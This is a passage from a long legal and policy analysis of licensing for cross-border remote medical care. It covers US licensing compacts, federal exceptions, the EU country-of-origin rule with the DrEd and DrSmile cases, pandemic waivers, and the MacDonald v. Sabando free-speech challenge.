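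| If another state withdraws permission | The right ends in that state, and the home state decides about the licence | Other licences are suspended for up to 90 days | Remote authorisation ends in all member states |
| Members | 43 (September 2025) | 46 (August 2026) | 43 (August 2025) |

### Why some states stayed out

California and New York had joined none of the occupational compacts in ICNLCA's August 2025 table, which covers 18 professions from nursing to cosmetology. Size alone doesn't explain this, because Texas helped found the nursing compact and Florida belongs to both the nursing and medical compacts.

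Union opposition is a better explanation in nursing. In New York, the governor put the compact in her budget proposal, but legislators left it out. According to Wikipedia's article *Nurse Licensure Compact*, the New York State Nurses Association and National Nurses United argued that the compact would lower the state's standards, weaken union protections and do nothing about the causes of nurse shortages, such as pay and working conditions. The Michigan Nurses Association and National Nurses United also opposed the bill that Michigan's House passed in 2025.

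The unions' argument about standards has some merit. The compact's uniform requirements are a minimum, and a state that demands more of its own nurses cannot impose the extra requirements on nurses who hold a multistate licence from another state. An Illinois bill tried to work around this limit by making employers require such nurses to complete continuing education and supply demographic data. But the unions' argument would also apply to any other form of mutual recognition, and nurses already take a national examination.

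Several states, including Illinois, Michigan, Minnesota and Nevada, refused the nursing compact but accepted the medical one. In February 2026 Alaska's House rejected an amendment to add the nursing compact to a health care bill, according to the Alaska Legislature's *House Journal Supplement* (2026). The bill covered compacts for doctors, psychologists and three other groups. According to the law firm Schwabe's *Alaska 2026 Legislative Recap* (2026), Alaska had a financial reason to pass the bill because its application for federal rural health funding required the state to enter licensing compacts.

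A state gives up less control under the medical compact than under the nursing compact. Its medical board still issues every licence, collects every fee and knows the name of every doctor who may treat the state's residents. Under the nursing compact, the state does none of this for nurses who live elsewhere. Some states have still objected to the medical compact. Oregon's medical board published a paper in January 2023 explaining its position on joining, and the compact's commission answered with 11 comments. In April 2025, South Carolina and Virginia belonged to the nursing compact but not the medical one, so states do not always prefer the compact that leaves them more control.

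A state can leave the medical compact by repealing the law that made it a member, but the withdrawal takes effect a year later to protect doctors who rely on the compact. Michigan nearly left without a repeal because its legislature had set the law to expire on 28 March 2026. The governor signed a renewal two days before that date, and the State of Michigan assured doctors in *March 27 2026 Michigan Expedited Medical Compact Licensees* (2026) that their licences would remain active. Iron Mountain Daily News reported in *Bill signed letting out-of-state physicians practice in Michigan* (2026) that a lapse would have affected thousands of doctors.

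The commission can also expel a state by majority vote for failing to meet its obligations, after giving it notice and help to comply. In August 2025 it met to consider whether Maryland was in default but postponed the decision. It still listed Maryland as a full participant a year later. Changing the compact is harder than expelling a member, since an amendment takes effect only when every member state has enacted it. With 44 legislatures involved, a mistake in the original text could last a long time.

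### When a compact needs Congress

The Constitution forbids a state from entering into "any Agreement or Compact with another State" without Congress's consent. Read literally, this would cover all three licensing compacts, and none has obtained that consent.

The Supreme Court has long read the clause more narrowly. In *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), it required consent only for agreements that tend to increase the states' political power in a way that may interfere with federal supremacy. Two neighbouring states would not need permission from Congress to drain a swamp on their border. The Court applied this test to a joint agency in *United States Steel Corp. v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978), upholding a tax compact without consent because the members gained no powers they lacked individually and each could reject the commission's rules or withdraw.

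The medical compact passes most of this test easily. Every state could already license doctors from elsewhere, and every member can leave. Rulemaking is the difficult part, because the commission's rules have "the force and effect of statutory law" in each member state, and a state cannot reject a rule it dislikes and stay in the compact. The compact limits this power by stating that the rules do not override a state's existing authority to regulate medicine. Congress's consent is probably unnecessary, since states have traditionally licensed doctors and sharing that work takes no power from the federal government.

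A compact could need Congress's consent if it entered a field that Congress already regulates, or gave states collective power over federal policy. Consent can also give a compact the status of federal law, as the Supreme Court held in *Cuyler v. Adams* (1981), if its subject is suitable for congressional legislation. States might want that status for an agreement they expected someone to challenge.

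### Evidence that compacts change anything

The best-known study, DePasquale and Stange's *Labor Supply Effects of Occupational Regulation* (2016), found no evidence that nurses worked more or moved more often after their state joined the original nursing compact. Both should have increased if licensing had been holding nurses back. Because states joined in different years, DePasquale and Stange could compare changes in nurses' work and movement as each state joined, using data on more than 1.8 million nurses and other health workers. They found no evidence of an increase even among people in counties bordering another member state, who had the most to gain from being able to work on both sides.

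One possible reason is that a second nursing licence was already fairly easy to get. Johnson and Kleiner (2020), in *Is Occupational Licensing a Barrier to Interstate Migration?*, studied 22 licensed occupations and found that people moved between states 7 per cent less often in occupations with state-specific examinations, but found no such reduction in occupations with national ones. Nurses and doctors both take national examinations. The remaining barrier is mainly paperwork and fees, which may matter little to someone already moving for a new job.

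Paperwork matters more to someone who wants to treat a few patients in each of many states, and the 2016 study was not designed to measure that. Its data also predate the 2018 redesign and the growth of telehealth during the pandemic. The result is good evidence against the claim that a compact will bring many more nurses to a state with a shortage, but weaker evidence about remote care.

The medical commission makes bolder claims for its own compact, citing an independent study by Deyo, Ghosh and Plemmons, *Access to Care and Physician-Practice Growth after the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact*. In August 2026 it summarised the study as finding the compact twice as effective as "any other action" in bringing physicians to a state. A 2025 leaflet from the commission had credited researchers with a stronger conclusion, that joining was twice as effective as all other legislative efforts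 combined. Neither claim includes the number of additional physicians or patients treated.

Licence counts do not provide that number either. Boards issued 3,633 licences through the compact in March 2026, compared with three in its first month, and nearly a quarter of all new physician licences now come through it. North Carolina received almost 1,400 compact applications in five months. Some of those doctors would have applied anyway by the slower route, and some will rarely use the licence. Radiologists may hold licences in many states to read scans from them, without meeting patients.

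The commission also reports that doctors intend to use their new licences in rural or underserved areas, as legislators usually hope. Its 2025 annual report gives the proportion as 20 per cent on one page and 54 per cent on others. Even a reliable figure would describe only intentions at the time of application. A convincing study would need to check whether people in a state that joined saw more out-of-state doctors, waited less or travelled shorter distances than similar people elsewhere.

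The compacts have reduced duplicated work for boards and applicants, and doctors seem to like them. In the commission's own survey, 94 per cent found the process beneficial. But Parker argues that the medical compact has failed to remove the licensing barrier, and its design supports that view, because a doctor still needs a licence from every state where she has a patient.

### Two federal alternatives

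Congress and federal agencies can go further than a compact, because valid federal law displaces, or preempts, conflicting state law. In 2018 the federal government used preemption in two narrow areas of health care, each with a different connecting factor.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health system for former members of the armed forces, had long allowed clinicians with a licence from any one state to work in its facilities in every state. Treating veterans remotely at home was less clearly legal, and many clinicians avoided it because they feared that a state board would discipline them for practising without a local licence. The department's rule *Authority of Health Care Providers to Practice Telehealth* (2018) removed that risk by allowing VA clinicians to treat VA patients remotely wherever either of them is, and by overriding conflicting state laws.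 Congress put the same authority into a statute a few weeks later.

A VA psychiatrist in Oregon who is licensed only there can treat a veteran at home in Florida. The rule allowing this covers VA employees but not contractors, and the psychiatrist must still follow federal law on controlled drugs.

The department can do without Florida's licence because it has other means of control. It hires the psychiatrist, sets the standards for the work, holds the patient's records and can dismiss a bad clinician. A veteran who suffers harm can usually claim against the federal government, which will still exist and be able to pay. The employer therefore does most of what the patient's medical board would have done. A private telehealth company also hires and dismisses clinicians, but it is unelected and has a financial interest in the outcome.

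The *Sports Medicine Licensure Clarity Act* (2018) deals with doctors who travel with their patients. Before the Act, a team physician licensed in Ohio who treated an injured player at a game in Michigan might have been practising there without a licence, and her malpractice insurer might have refused to cover a claim. Congress addressed both problems by treating the care as if she had given it in Ohio. Her insurance must cover it, and she counts as meeting Michigan's licensing requirements to the extent that they are substantially similar to Ohio's.

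The act applies to physicians, athletic trainers and other health professionals who work under a written agreement with an athlete, a team, a school or a sport's governing body. They must tell their insurer about the work in advance. The act does not cover care in a hospital or other health facility, or care given while a locally licensed provider is taking the athlete to one. At that point the athlete enters Michigan's health system, and its usual rules apply to her.

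This rare exception to the patient-location rule was acceptable because the doctor and the player already know each other, both expect to go home after the game, and an injured player can easily complain to the Ohio board. Michigan has little reason to require its own licence for a relationship that began and will continue elsewhere. The same reasoning would apply to the woman who is visiting her daughter and whose own doctor has treated her for ten years, but Congress has not extended the exception to ordinary patients.

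Campaigners want Congress to act more broadly. *ATA Action Launches Cross-State Care Coalition to Advance Bipartisan Federal Telehealth Licensure* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the telehealth lobby group ATA Action and Johns Hopkins launched a coalition in September 2026 for federal legislation on licensing across state lines. Like the nursing compact, Parker's plan for national recognition would depend on the licence from the state where the professional lives. It relies on the Constitution's full faith and credit clause, which lets Congress decide what effect one state's laws have in another. States would keep the power to issue licences and regulate medical practice within their borders, but California and New York could no longer stay out.

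## Europe's choice of the provider's country, 2000 to 2026

Under the American nursing compact, a nurse needs only her home licence but must follow the law of the patient's state. In the European Union, a doctor in Portugal who treats a patient in Finland by video needs only Portuguese authorisation and also follows Portuguese rules. This arrangement comes from two EU laws, passed in 2000 and 2011, although the EU's highest court did not confirm it until September 2025.

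### The two directives

The European Union's *Directive 2000/31/EC* (2000), usually called the E-Commerce Directive, was intended to remove obstacles to online trade, including uncertainty over which country's rules applied. It covers services that customers request individually and receive electronically, at a distance and normally for payment. Like all EU directives, it is a law that each member state puts into effect through its own legislation.

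Article 3 contains the country-of-origin rule. Each member state must make providers established on its territory comply with its own law, and other member states may not restrict those providers' services for reasons the directive covers. Those reasons include qualifications, authorisation, quality, advertising and liability.

To stop companies from abusing this rule by renting a server in a lenient country, the directive defines establishment by business activity. A company is established where it pursues its business from a fixed base for an indefinite period, regardless of where its servers are or where people can open its website. If it has several bases, the one that provides the service in question counts. In the Munich case, the servers in Canada would be irrelevant, but the Texan company would not benefit from the rule, which applies only to providers established in the EU.

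The E-Commerce Directive covers only some medical services. It excludes advice that requires a physical examination, and a list attached to a related directive also excludes medical consultations by telephone or fax. It can cover a video consultation or an online questionnaire.

The second law is the European Union's *Directive 2011/24/EU* (2011), or Patients' Rights Directive. Much of it concerns when health insurance at home must pay for treatment abroad. Article 4 requires providers to follow EU safety law and the law and quality standards of the "Member State of treatment", which for ordinary care is the country where the patient receives it. Article 3(d) makes an exception for telemedicine, which "is considered to be provided" in the country where the provider is established. If a patient in Finland has a remote consultation with a provider established in Portugal, the directive therefore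 treats Portugal as the place of treatment.

Other EU rules, not these two directives, determine which court may hear a private lawsuit and whose law governs it. The Patients' Rights Directive defines healthcare as services that health professionals provide, so it would probably not apply if an AI agent recommended a drug with no professional involved. The E-Commerce Directive might still cover the agent as an online service.

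### Why member states could accept the rule

A country that accepts the country-of-origin rule lets foreign regulators decide how doctors may treat its residents. Accepting this was easier for EU members than it would have been for American states in the 1990s, partly because the EU treaties already prohibited most barriers to cross-border services. The European Commission (2012) warned in a staff paper on telemedicine that even administrative and reimbursement hurdles might count as barriers, and that member states would have to prove such barriers were justified. Even without the country-of-origin rule, a country that required its own licence for every remote doctor would have had to defend that requirement.

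Member states also shared minimum rules. By 2000, EU law covered unfair contract terms, distance selling, defective products and the advertising of medicines. The E-Commerce Directive also required online professionals to publish their address, their professional body, their title and the country that granted it. Under the Patients' Rights Directive, the provider's country must have a complaints procedure and a system of liability insurance or an equivalent, and patients have a right to their records. Separate EU legislation sets minimum training for doctors, nurses and dentists. The American nursing compact stalled until its members agreed on uniform requirements, so common standards seem to have mattered in both Europe and the United States.

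National governments kept control of public money. Each country decides which treatments its health insurance covers, and it can apply the same conditions to remote care from abroad as to care at home. For example, a patient may need an assessment by her own general practitioner before she can claim. The European Union also promised in the preamble not to undermine the "fundamental ethical choices" of member states.

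The E-Commerce Directive also lets a country act against a particular online service from another member state if the service harms public health or consumers, or seriously threatens to. Before acting, the country must ask the provider's country to deal with the problem and must notify the Commission, but in an emergency it can act first and explain afterwards.

The common rules covered who counts as a doctor and whether patients can claim compensation, but not what a doctor must do before prescribing. Countries that agreed about medical training could still disagree, as Germany and Britain did, about whether a doctor may prescribe for someone she has never met.

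### DrEd and the German pharmacies

David Meinertz founded DrEd, an online medical practice, in London in 2010. Its German-speaking doctors treated patients in Germany for sexual disorders and other conditions. According to *DrEd.com*, an article on the German medical news site DocCheck, a short television item raised visits to DrEd's website from 150 to more than 5,000 while the programme was still on air.

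DrEd's doctors used online questionnaires to decide whether to prescribe, as Christian Hageseth had done in Colorado. But DrEd operated openly, from a country that then belonged to the EU, and it refused to prescribe strong painkillers or sleeping tablets because people might misuse them. Meinertz said DrEd treated patients only when remote treatment made sense.

Doctors in Germany generally could not work this way. DocCheck's *Fernbehandlung* describes one regional medical chamber that allowed wholly remote treatment only in pilot projects, which needed its approval and an evaluation.

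German regulators had no authority over a doctor in London, and Article 11 of the Patients' Rights Directive required Germany to let its pharmacies fill prescriptions from other member states. The article permits restrictions only if they are non-discriminatory and necessary to protect health, or if they respond to real doubts about a particular prescription. German legislators therefore regulated the pharmacies. According to Osborne Clarke's *Between Consulting and Treatment*, an amendment to the medicines law that took effect on 24 December 2016 barred pharmacies in Germany from dispensing prescription drugs if the doctor and patient had clearly never met. The ban covered both German and foreign prescriptions, but it mainly affected foreign services because few German doctors prescribed without meeting the patient.

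DocCheck's *DrEd zieht Ass aus dem Ärmel* (2016) reports that critics called the amendment "Lex DrEd". It was unclear how a pharmacist was supposed to tell whether doctor and patient had met. DrEd complained in a press statement, *AMG-Novelle* (2016), that a parliamentary committee had cemented the ban on remote prescribing.

Meinertz had already planned to get around it by using mail-order pharmacies outside Germany. DocCheck's *Online-Rezepte* points out that a German law of this kind binds only medical practices and pharmacies based in Germany. A patient in Hamburg could still fill in the questionnaire, get a prescription from London and receive the tablets by post from, say, the Netherlands.

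The German law probably hindered DrEd without stopping it. The company, later renamed Zava, describes itself as the leading provider of telemedicine for patients in Germany and Europe. Brexit threatened its original legal position more seriously, because the EU's country-of-origin rule does not protect a practice established outside the EU.

### The DrSmile case

The Austrian dispute was about straightening teeth. The dentist, whom the court papers call UJ, had her own practice in Austria and worked as a partner of two German companies from an international dental group. One, Urban Technology, marketed transparent aligners (removable splints that move the teeth) under the brand name DrSmile. The other, DZK Deutsche Zahnklinik, had a German licence to run a dental clinic, although its owners were not dentists.

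Patients booked an appointment with UJ through the DrSmile website. At her practice, she took their medical history, explained the treatment, scanned the jaw in 3D and did any preparatory dental work. She then sent the images and a recommendation to the German clinic. The clinic obtained the aligners through Urban Technology and monitored progress through an app, to which patients regularly sent photographs of their teeth. Each patient had a treatment contract only with the clinic, and the clinic paid UJ.

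The Austrian Dental Chamber, a public body that represents dentists, asked a court to stop UJ from taking part. Austrian law requires dentists to practise personally and directly, and only dentists may own a group practice. The chamber argued that the German clinic was practising dentistry in Austria, through UJ, without permission. A court in Klagenfurt refused an interim ban, but an appeal court in Graz largely granted it. In January 2024 the Austrian Supreme Court put questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law but leaves the national court to decide the case.

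The Austrian judges asked whether Article 3(d) sets a general country-of-origin rule or only determines which treatments abroad an insurer must pay for. They also asked whether a whole course of treatment can count as telemedicine if it includes some physical examinations, and if so, whether the remote part must be the larger one. They asked whether the clinic had to follow Austrian professional rules, perhaps because it "moved" to Austria when a local dentist acted for it, and whether Austria's dentistry law was compatible with the freedom to provide services.

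The Court of Justice of the European Union began its ruling in *C-115/24* (2025) by defining telemedicine, which no EU law had done. It held that the term covers only care that a provider in one member state gives to a patient insured in another, when the two are in different places and the care is provided "exclusively via information and communication technologies", in the English wording quoted by Pinsent Masons. The judges relied partly on the ordinary meaning of "tele". They also noted that Article 3(d) makes telemedicine an exception to the general rule that care takes place where the patient receives it, and courts interpret exceptions narrowly.

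The Court applied its definition, including the word "exclusively", to each act of care separately, so a single visit to a dentist does not take the whole treatment out of telemedicine and put all of it under Austrian law. The clinic's remote care is telemedicine, so German law governs it, even though the same patient also saw UJ in person. UJ's scan is not telemedicine, however advanced the scanner, so Austrian law governs it. It makes no difference which part is larger. *Grenzüberschreitende Telemedizin*, a peer-reviewed commentary on the case, interprets the ruling the same way.

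The Austrian court had suggested a different approach, based on an earlier judgment about Airbnb. In cases about online platforms, the Court asks whether the online service is an integral part of a larger service of another kind. The Court declined to use that test here, reasoning that each act of healthcare requires its own professional skills and so remains distinct even when several acts serve one treatment. It had similarly divided up the sale of contact lenses in 2010, holding that the E-Commerce Directive covered the online sale but not the delivery or any medical advice that required an examination.

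The Court also accepted a practical argument from the European Commission. If one country's law covered the whole treatment, a doctor who examined patients at her own practice could be subject to another country's rules on safety, hygiene and liability just because colleagues abroad were treating the same patients remotely.

After defining telemedicine, the Court confirmed the country-of-origin rule. Article 3(d) applies to the whole Patients' Rights Directive, including the duty in Article 4 to follow the law and standards of the country of treatment. A remote provider must therefore follow its own country's law and EU law, but need not follow the professional rules of the patient's country. The E-Commerce Directive leads to the same result for care it covers.

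The clinic had not moved to Austria either. EU law on professional qualifications lets a country apply its professional rules to practitioners who come there temporarily, but the Court held that in telemedicine only the service crosses the border. The judges also considered it artificial to treat UJ's work as the clinic's merely because the two had a contract, since she was an authorised dentist giving her own care.

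This undermined the chamber's claim that the German clinic was practising in Austria, but UJ was still subject to Austrian law. She treated patients at her own practice and so provided no cross-border service, which meant she could not rely on the EU's freedom to provide services to challenge her own country's rules. The Court therefore did not decide whether those rules were compatible with that freedom, and it left the Austrian courts to decide whether her cooperation with the clinic was lawful.

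The division is clear in principle but awkward for a patient whose treatment goes wrong. If her teeth move in the wrong direction, UJ may have made a poor scan, the clinic may have planned the treatment badly, or its staff may have missed a warning sign in her photographs. Austrian authorities can examine the scan and German authorities the planning and monitoring, but neither supervises the whole treatment, so she may have to work out what went wrong before she knows where to complain. Her contract with the clinic gives her one obvious party to sue, which helps with compensation but does not let either regulator review the whole case.

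### Advertising Irish treatment in Germany

Ärztekammer für Wien's *EuGH C‑115/24* (2025), a notice on the judgment from Vienna's medical chamber, explained that providers properly authorised at home need not also meet the professional rules of the patient's country for purely remote work. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) welcomed the certainty this gave digital health companies, but warned that national restrictions, for example in Germany, still set narrow limits.

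One of those limits is now before the Court of Justice as case C-265/26. A company established in Germany advertised treatments there that affiliated doctors in Ireland provided on the basis of an online questionnaire. Section 9 of Germany's health advertising law bans advertisements for remote treatment that falls short of the professional standards recognised in Germany. According to Taylor Wessing's *Request for a preliminary ruling by Federal Court of Justice* (2026), Germany's Federal Court of Justice suspended the case and asked whether the freedom to provide services rules out such a ban when the doctors are established in another member state.

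The German judges have already concluded that the ban restricts this freedom. A restriction can still be lawful if the public interest justifies it, so the outcome will probably depend on whether protecting patients' health justifies the ban.

The country-of-origin rule partly supports both sides. The advertiser is in Germany, which suggests that German law should govern the advertising, but the doctors are in Ireland, and after the DrSmile judgment Irish law governs how they treat patients. Germany can argue that Irish doctors remain free to treat Germans, and that the ban applies equally to advertisements for remote treatment by German doctors. The company can reply that patients will not use a service they have never heard of, and that Germany is judging Irish treatment by German standards, which the Patients' Rights Directive does not require Irish doctors to meet.

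The company's second objection is strong, because whether the advertisement is lawful depends on how the doctor works, even if every claim in it is true. Germany could prohibit misleading claims about remote treatment without assessing Irish medical practice. But Germany's concern is reasonable, because EU law sets no common standard for prescribing by questionnaire, and an advertisement may persuade a patient to try it.

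In all these disputes, the patient's country acted, or tried to act, through someone on its own territory. Public insurers give it another means of control, which the Patients' Rights Directive expressly allows.

| Who is within reach | What the patient's country can do or has tried | How a remote provider might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacies | Stop them filling prescriptions when doctor and patient have never met, as Germany did in 2016 | Use a pharmacy in another country |
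| Local clinicians | Apply its own professional rules to their in-person work | Offer only treatment that needs no visit |
| Advertisers | Ban advertising for care below local standards, if the Court allows it | Advertise from another member state |
| Public insurers | Apply local conditions before paying | Charge patients directly |

If the Court upholds the German ban, other countries could use advertising rules to impose their own standards on much of the remote care that reaches their residents. Companies might respond by moving their marketing abroad, as DrEd did with its pharmacies. If the Court rejects the ban, Germany would have to rely more on the Irish authorities.

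### One supervisor for everyone

The country-of-origin rule is much cheaper for providers than the American system, which requires a separate licence for each state. A doctor in Dublin who treats patients remotely in twenty EU countries needs only her Irish registration and has one set of professional rules to learn. This could matter most to small practices and to patients with rare conditions, who may be too few in any one country to justify the cost of a separate licence.

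The rule also works when patients travel. If a woman from Lyon video-calls her French doctor while visiting Milan, French law still applies, and the doctor does not need to ask where she is. A provider always knows where it is established, and its patients can look it up.

Enforcement is also simpler than it was for California in the Hageseth case. The country whose law applies issued the doctor's licence and can suspend it without help from anyone.

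The drawback is that patients everywhere depend on how diligently one country uses those powers. The preamble to the E-Commerce Directive calls for the authority in the provider's country to protect all EU citizens, not only its own. But an Irish regulator answers to Irish voters and, like an American state board, has reason to put local complaints first. A government may also hesitate to act against a major employer in its country. Data protection has the same problem, where a lead authority in one member state supervises a company's cross-border activities.

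The disputes over DrEd and DrSmile do not show that any regulator neglected foreign patients. German legislators and an Austrian professional body, not injured patients, started the disputes. The Austrian body exists to defend dentists' interests, and some of the opposition may have been meant to avoid competition. But patients who suffer minor harm from a foreign online service may not pursue a complaint, so the lack of prominent complaints is weak evidence that supervision works.

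Companies might also choose to settle in whichever country supervises them least. The E-Commerce Directive's preamble cites the Court's exception for providers that establish themselves abroad to evade another country's law, but the exception covers only providers that direct all or most of their activity to that country. It would be hard to apply to a platform that serves ten countries from a lenient eleventh. The patient's country could instead use the safeguard against harmful services, but it would normally have to ask the lenient country to act first, and it would have to proceed one service at a time.

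Patients who do complain have to deal with a foreign system, because under the Patients' Rights Directive they seek remedies under the law of the provider's country. Each country must run a contact point that explains how to complain and whether a provider has the right to practise, but it need not offer that information in foreign languages. A patient who wants compensation may be able to sue at home under other EU rules, and the provider's insurance should pay at least part of a successful claim. After almost a decade of the directive, *The relationship between the Regulations on the coordination of social security systems* still listed clear information for patients and cross-border telemedicine among its outstanding issues.

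Common European standards for remote care would remove much of the reason to distrust another country's supervision. If all member states agreed on when a doctor may prescribe from a questionnaire, it would matter less which of them enforced the rule. The draft law creating the European Health Data Space, a system for sharing medical records, included an article on telemedicine, but EU legislators deleted it after member states resisted. The Commission must report by 25 October 2027 on how the Patients' Rights Directive is working, and could propose standards then.

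Even a successful rule of this kind would be hard to extend beyond the EU. Germany can defer to Irish supervision because both countries are subject to the same minimum rules, and the Commission and the Court of Justice can act if either breaks them. Germany has no such assurance about a health service from Texas, and the country-of-origin rule does not require it to defer to Texas's supervision.

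## Pandemic waivers and the court challenge that followed, 2020 to 2026

American states briefly came close to the European arrangement in 2020. When Covid-19 made waiting rooms dangerous, every state relaxed its licensing rules in some form, and doctors licensed in one state began treating patients in others by video and telephone. The federal government suspended Medicare's requirement that doctors hold a licence where their patients are, but this affected only whether Medicare would pay, and doctors still needed the patient's state to permit them to practise.

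New Jersey's waiver, as Hardiman summarised it from the complaint in *MacDonald*, let out-of-state doctors give their existing patients any kind of remote care, and give anyone care for Covid-19. The state also waived its application fees and licensed qualified doctors within 24 hours. The waiver was a form of mutual recognition rather than a country-of-origin rule, because New Jersey accepted a Massachusetts licence as enough but did not hand supervision over to Massachusetts, and could end the permission when it chose.

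Most waivers depended on an emergency declaration, so they ended on different dates in different states. By August 2026, California was again one of about 30 states with tight limits on telemedicine across state lines, according to *The doctor who helped save her is in another state* (Lopez, 2026). Hospitals helped enforce these limits by stopping their own doctors from calling patients in other states.

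### What patients did while the rules were suspended

The waivers gave researchers a natural experiment. States had removed a barrier almost overnight, so any rise in care across state lines might show how much care the barrier had prevented.

The clearest figures come from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and some disabled Americans. *Receipt of Out-of-State Telemedicine Visits Among Medicare Beneficiaries During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Mehrotra, Huskamp and colleagues, 2022) covers claims from the first half of 2021. About 8.4 million people had a telemedicine visit in that period, and 5 per cent of them had at least one with a clinician in another state. People in counties near a state border accounted for 57 per cent of the out-of-state visits. In 63 per cent of all out-of-state visits, the patient had already seen the same clinician in person since March 2019.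 Nearly two-thirds of out-of-state visits were for primary care or mental health. Cancer patients had almost 10 per cent of their telemedicine visits with out-of-state clinicians, an unusually high share.

Most of these patients seem to have been calling a doctor they already knew, often in the next state. There is little sign that a national market opened up. An exemption for existing patients, like the first part of New Jersey's waiver, would have allowed most of the visits without changing the rule for new patients.

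Medicare claims omit a good deal, though. Some of these clinicians, especially near borders, probably held both states' licences and would have made the calls anyway. Researchers also had no state without a waiver to use as a comparison, and the waivers came just as patients everywhere were avoiding clinics. Claims also usually list the patient's home address. If a retired New Yorker spending the winter in Florida called her New York doctor, the data would show her receiving care in her own state, although under the patient-location rule her doctor would be practising in Florida.

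Claims also cannot show whether the care was good, because they record only that a visit took place, its purpose and its cost. A patient whose doctor in another state missed a tumour might complain to either medical board, or to neither. Medicare has no record of people who pay a website themselves, as John McKay did for his fluoxetine, and a missing licence may matter most in those cases. The doctors who later sued New Jersey alleged that two years of relaxed rules had caused no harm. This is plausible because so many patients already knew their doctor, but Hardiman cites no study of complaints or injuries that would test it.

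### A narrow exception fails in California

Lopez reports that California already lets people with life-threatening conditions consult doctors in other states remotely, but that the exception does not cover patients in remission. A woman in the Santa Clarita Valley no longer qualifies because immunotherapy at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston brought her thyroid cancer under control. Her doctor there had been following her progress by video, and she now has to travel to Texas for the same appointments.

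She and her husband, a doctor, proposed extending the exception to remission, and Senator Roger Niello introduced a bill to do so, S.B. 1002, in February 2026. The Medical Board of California and the California Medical Association objected that doctors elsewhere might not know California's laws and standards of care, and that the state would struggle to oversee or discipline them. The bill passed the Senate but died in an Assembly committee.

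Marc Berman, who heads that committee, overstated the problem when he told Lopez that a Californian would have "no recourse" if an out-of-state doctor were negligent. The patient could complain to the Texas board, which can revoke the doctor's licence, or sue in Texas, but she could not turn to a board that answers to Californians.

Berman preferred the options that doctors and patients already have. The doctor can get a Californian licence, the patient can travel, or the patient's local doctor can join the call. Shannon MacDonald, a cancer specialist in Boston, told Lopez that she had 35 patients in clinic that day and could hardly coordinate video calls with other doctors who were just as busy. She estimated that a licence in every state would cost about $90,000 and require hours of paperwork and periodic renewals.

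### Two specialists and their New Jersey patients

By then, MacDonald had spent more than two years suing New Jersey. She works at Massachusetts General Hospital, where she treats rare childhood cancers with proton therapy, a form of radiation. One of her patients, called J.A. in the court papers, was 18 months old when she treated him for a rare brain tumour. His family moved to Boston for two months, according to *Does the Constitution protect a cancer patient's right to call his doctor?* (Caruso, 2026), an article from the Pacific Legal Foundation, the public interest law firm that brought the case.

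J.A., now a teenager in New Jersey, has a scan every year in case the cancer returns. When he lived in New York, one scan showed an anomaly, and MacDonald advised the family remotely. His father wants to be able to call her again if a scan in New Jersey shows another one. The other doctor in the case, Paul Gardner, is a neurosurgeon in Pittsburgh who wants to discuss treatment options with New Jersey patients without making them travel. Hank Jennings, who had surgery in Pittsburgh when he was 19, joined the suit because he needs periodic follow-up.

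Both doctors could have applied for New Jersey licences. They said the ordinary application costs $550 and takes three months on average, while the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact route costs $700 and takes weeks. The $700 matches the price of the compact's letter of qualification alone, so New Jersey's licence fee is probably extra. The doctors did not want to use either route because Massachusetts and Pennsylvania had already checked them against essentially the same standards.

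The doctors filed the case in December 2023, according to CCHP's *New Jersey Telemedicine Licensure Court Case*. Their four constitutional claims concerned freedom of speech, interstate commerce, discrimination against people from other states, and a parent's right to direct a child's medical care. In *MacDonald v. Sabando*, the trial judge, Kiel, granted New Jersey's motion to dismiss. On such a motion, judges assume that the facts in the complaint are true and ask whether they would amount to a violation. The doctors appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey and Pennsylvania. It decided the appeal on 31 August 2026 with only two judges because the third had become unavailable after the hearing.

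### Chiles v. Salazar and the limits on professional regulation

A few months before that decision, the Supreme Court made it harder for states to defend restrictions on what professionals say. Colorado barred licensed therapists from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to offer acceptance and support. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only talk therapy, argued that the state was censoring her. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), eight of nine justices sided with her.

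Colorado had argued that therapy is a treatment, and that states may regulate treatment even if that incidentally restricts speech. The Court limited that argument to laws that restrict speech because it is closely connected to unlawful conduct. A law does not qualify just because it mostly covers conduct and only sometimes covers speech. Colorado's law also favored one opinion over another, because it let a therapist encourage a teenager in one direction but not the other. Courts call this viewpoint discrimination and treat it as the worst kind of restriction on speech.

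The Court distinguished Colorado's law from licensing laws, which traditionally set the training and other credentials needed to enter a profession. On this reasoning, New Jersey may ask whether MacDonald is competent to advise J.A.'s family about a scan. Once it has licensed her, it would find it very hard to forbid her to take one side in a medical dispute over what the family should do next. States can also act against incompetent advice through malpractice rules, and the Supreme Court accepted in 2018 that these may cover malpractice that consists of words.

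### From protected speech to a permissible licence

Hardiman began by agreeing with the doctors that a state regulates speech when it requires a licence to give advice. He reasoned that MacDonald and Gardner wanted only to talk to patients, so their advice was speech.

Hardiman next considered whether New Jersey's law depends on what the speaker says. If a law does, courts normally apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that it has a compelling reason and has restricted no more speech than necessary, and few laws survive that test. He held that New Jersey's law does, because an unlicensed doctor breaks it by giving a diagnosis or recommending a treatment.

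He compared it with a sign ordinance in Austin, Texas, which the Supreme Court had treated as neutral. An official had to read a sign to learn whether it advertised something on the same premises, but only the location mattered. In 2023 the federal appeals court in New York had also called a licensing law for mental-health counsellors neutral, because it depended on the therapeutic purpose of a conversation, not its topic. The difference between counsellors and doctors seems small here, since a diagnosis also has a purpose, and New Jersey could perhaps redraft its definition of medical practice to refer to the purpose of a conversation.

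New Jersey offered two reasons to avoid strict scrutiny, and Hardiman rejected both. The state first argued that the law regulates medical practice, which is mostly conduct. This argument failed after *Chiles* because the doctors might advise a patient without ever treating him physically, and any physical treatment would take place lawfully in a state where they were licensed. The state also argued that licensing laws for traditionally regulated professions are exempt from close review, but the Supreme Court had held in 2018 that professionals' speech is not a separate category with weaker protection.

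Hardiman upheld the law because of its history. The Supreme Court accepts that a long tradition of restricting a kind of speech can justify less strict review, and in 2024 it relied on such a tradition to uphold a federal rule against including people's names in trademarks without their permission. Medical licensing is older than the United States, and Hardiman argued that it has always restricted speech because early medicine was mostly talk. English physicians left manual work to surgeons and apothecaries, and early American doctors often diagnosed patients by questioning them.

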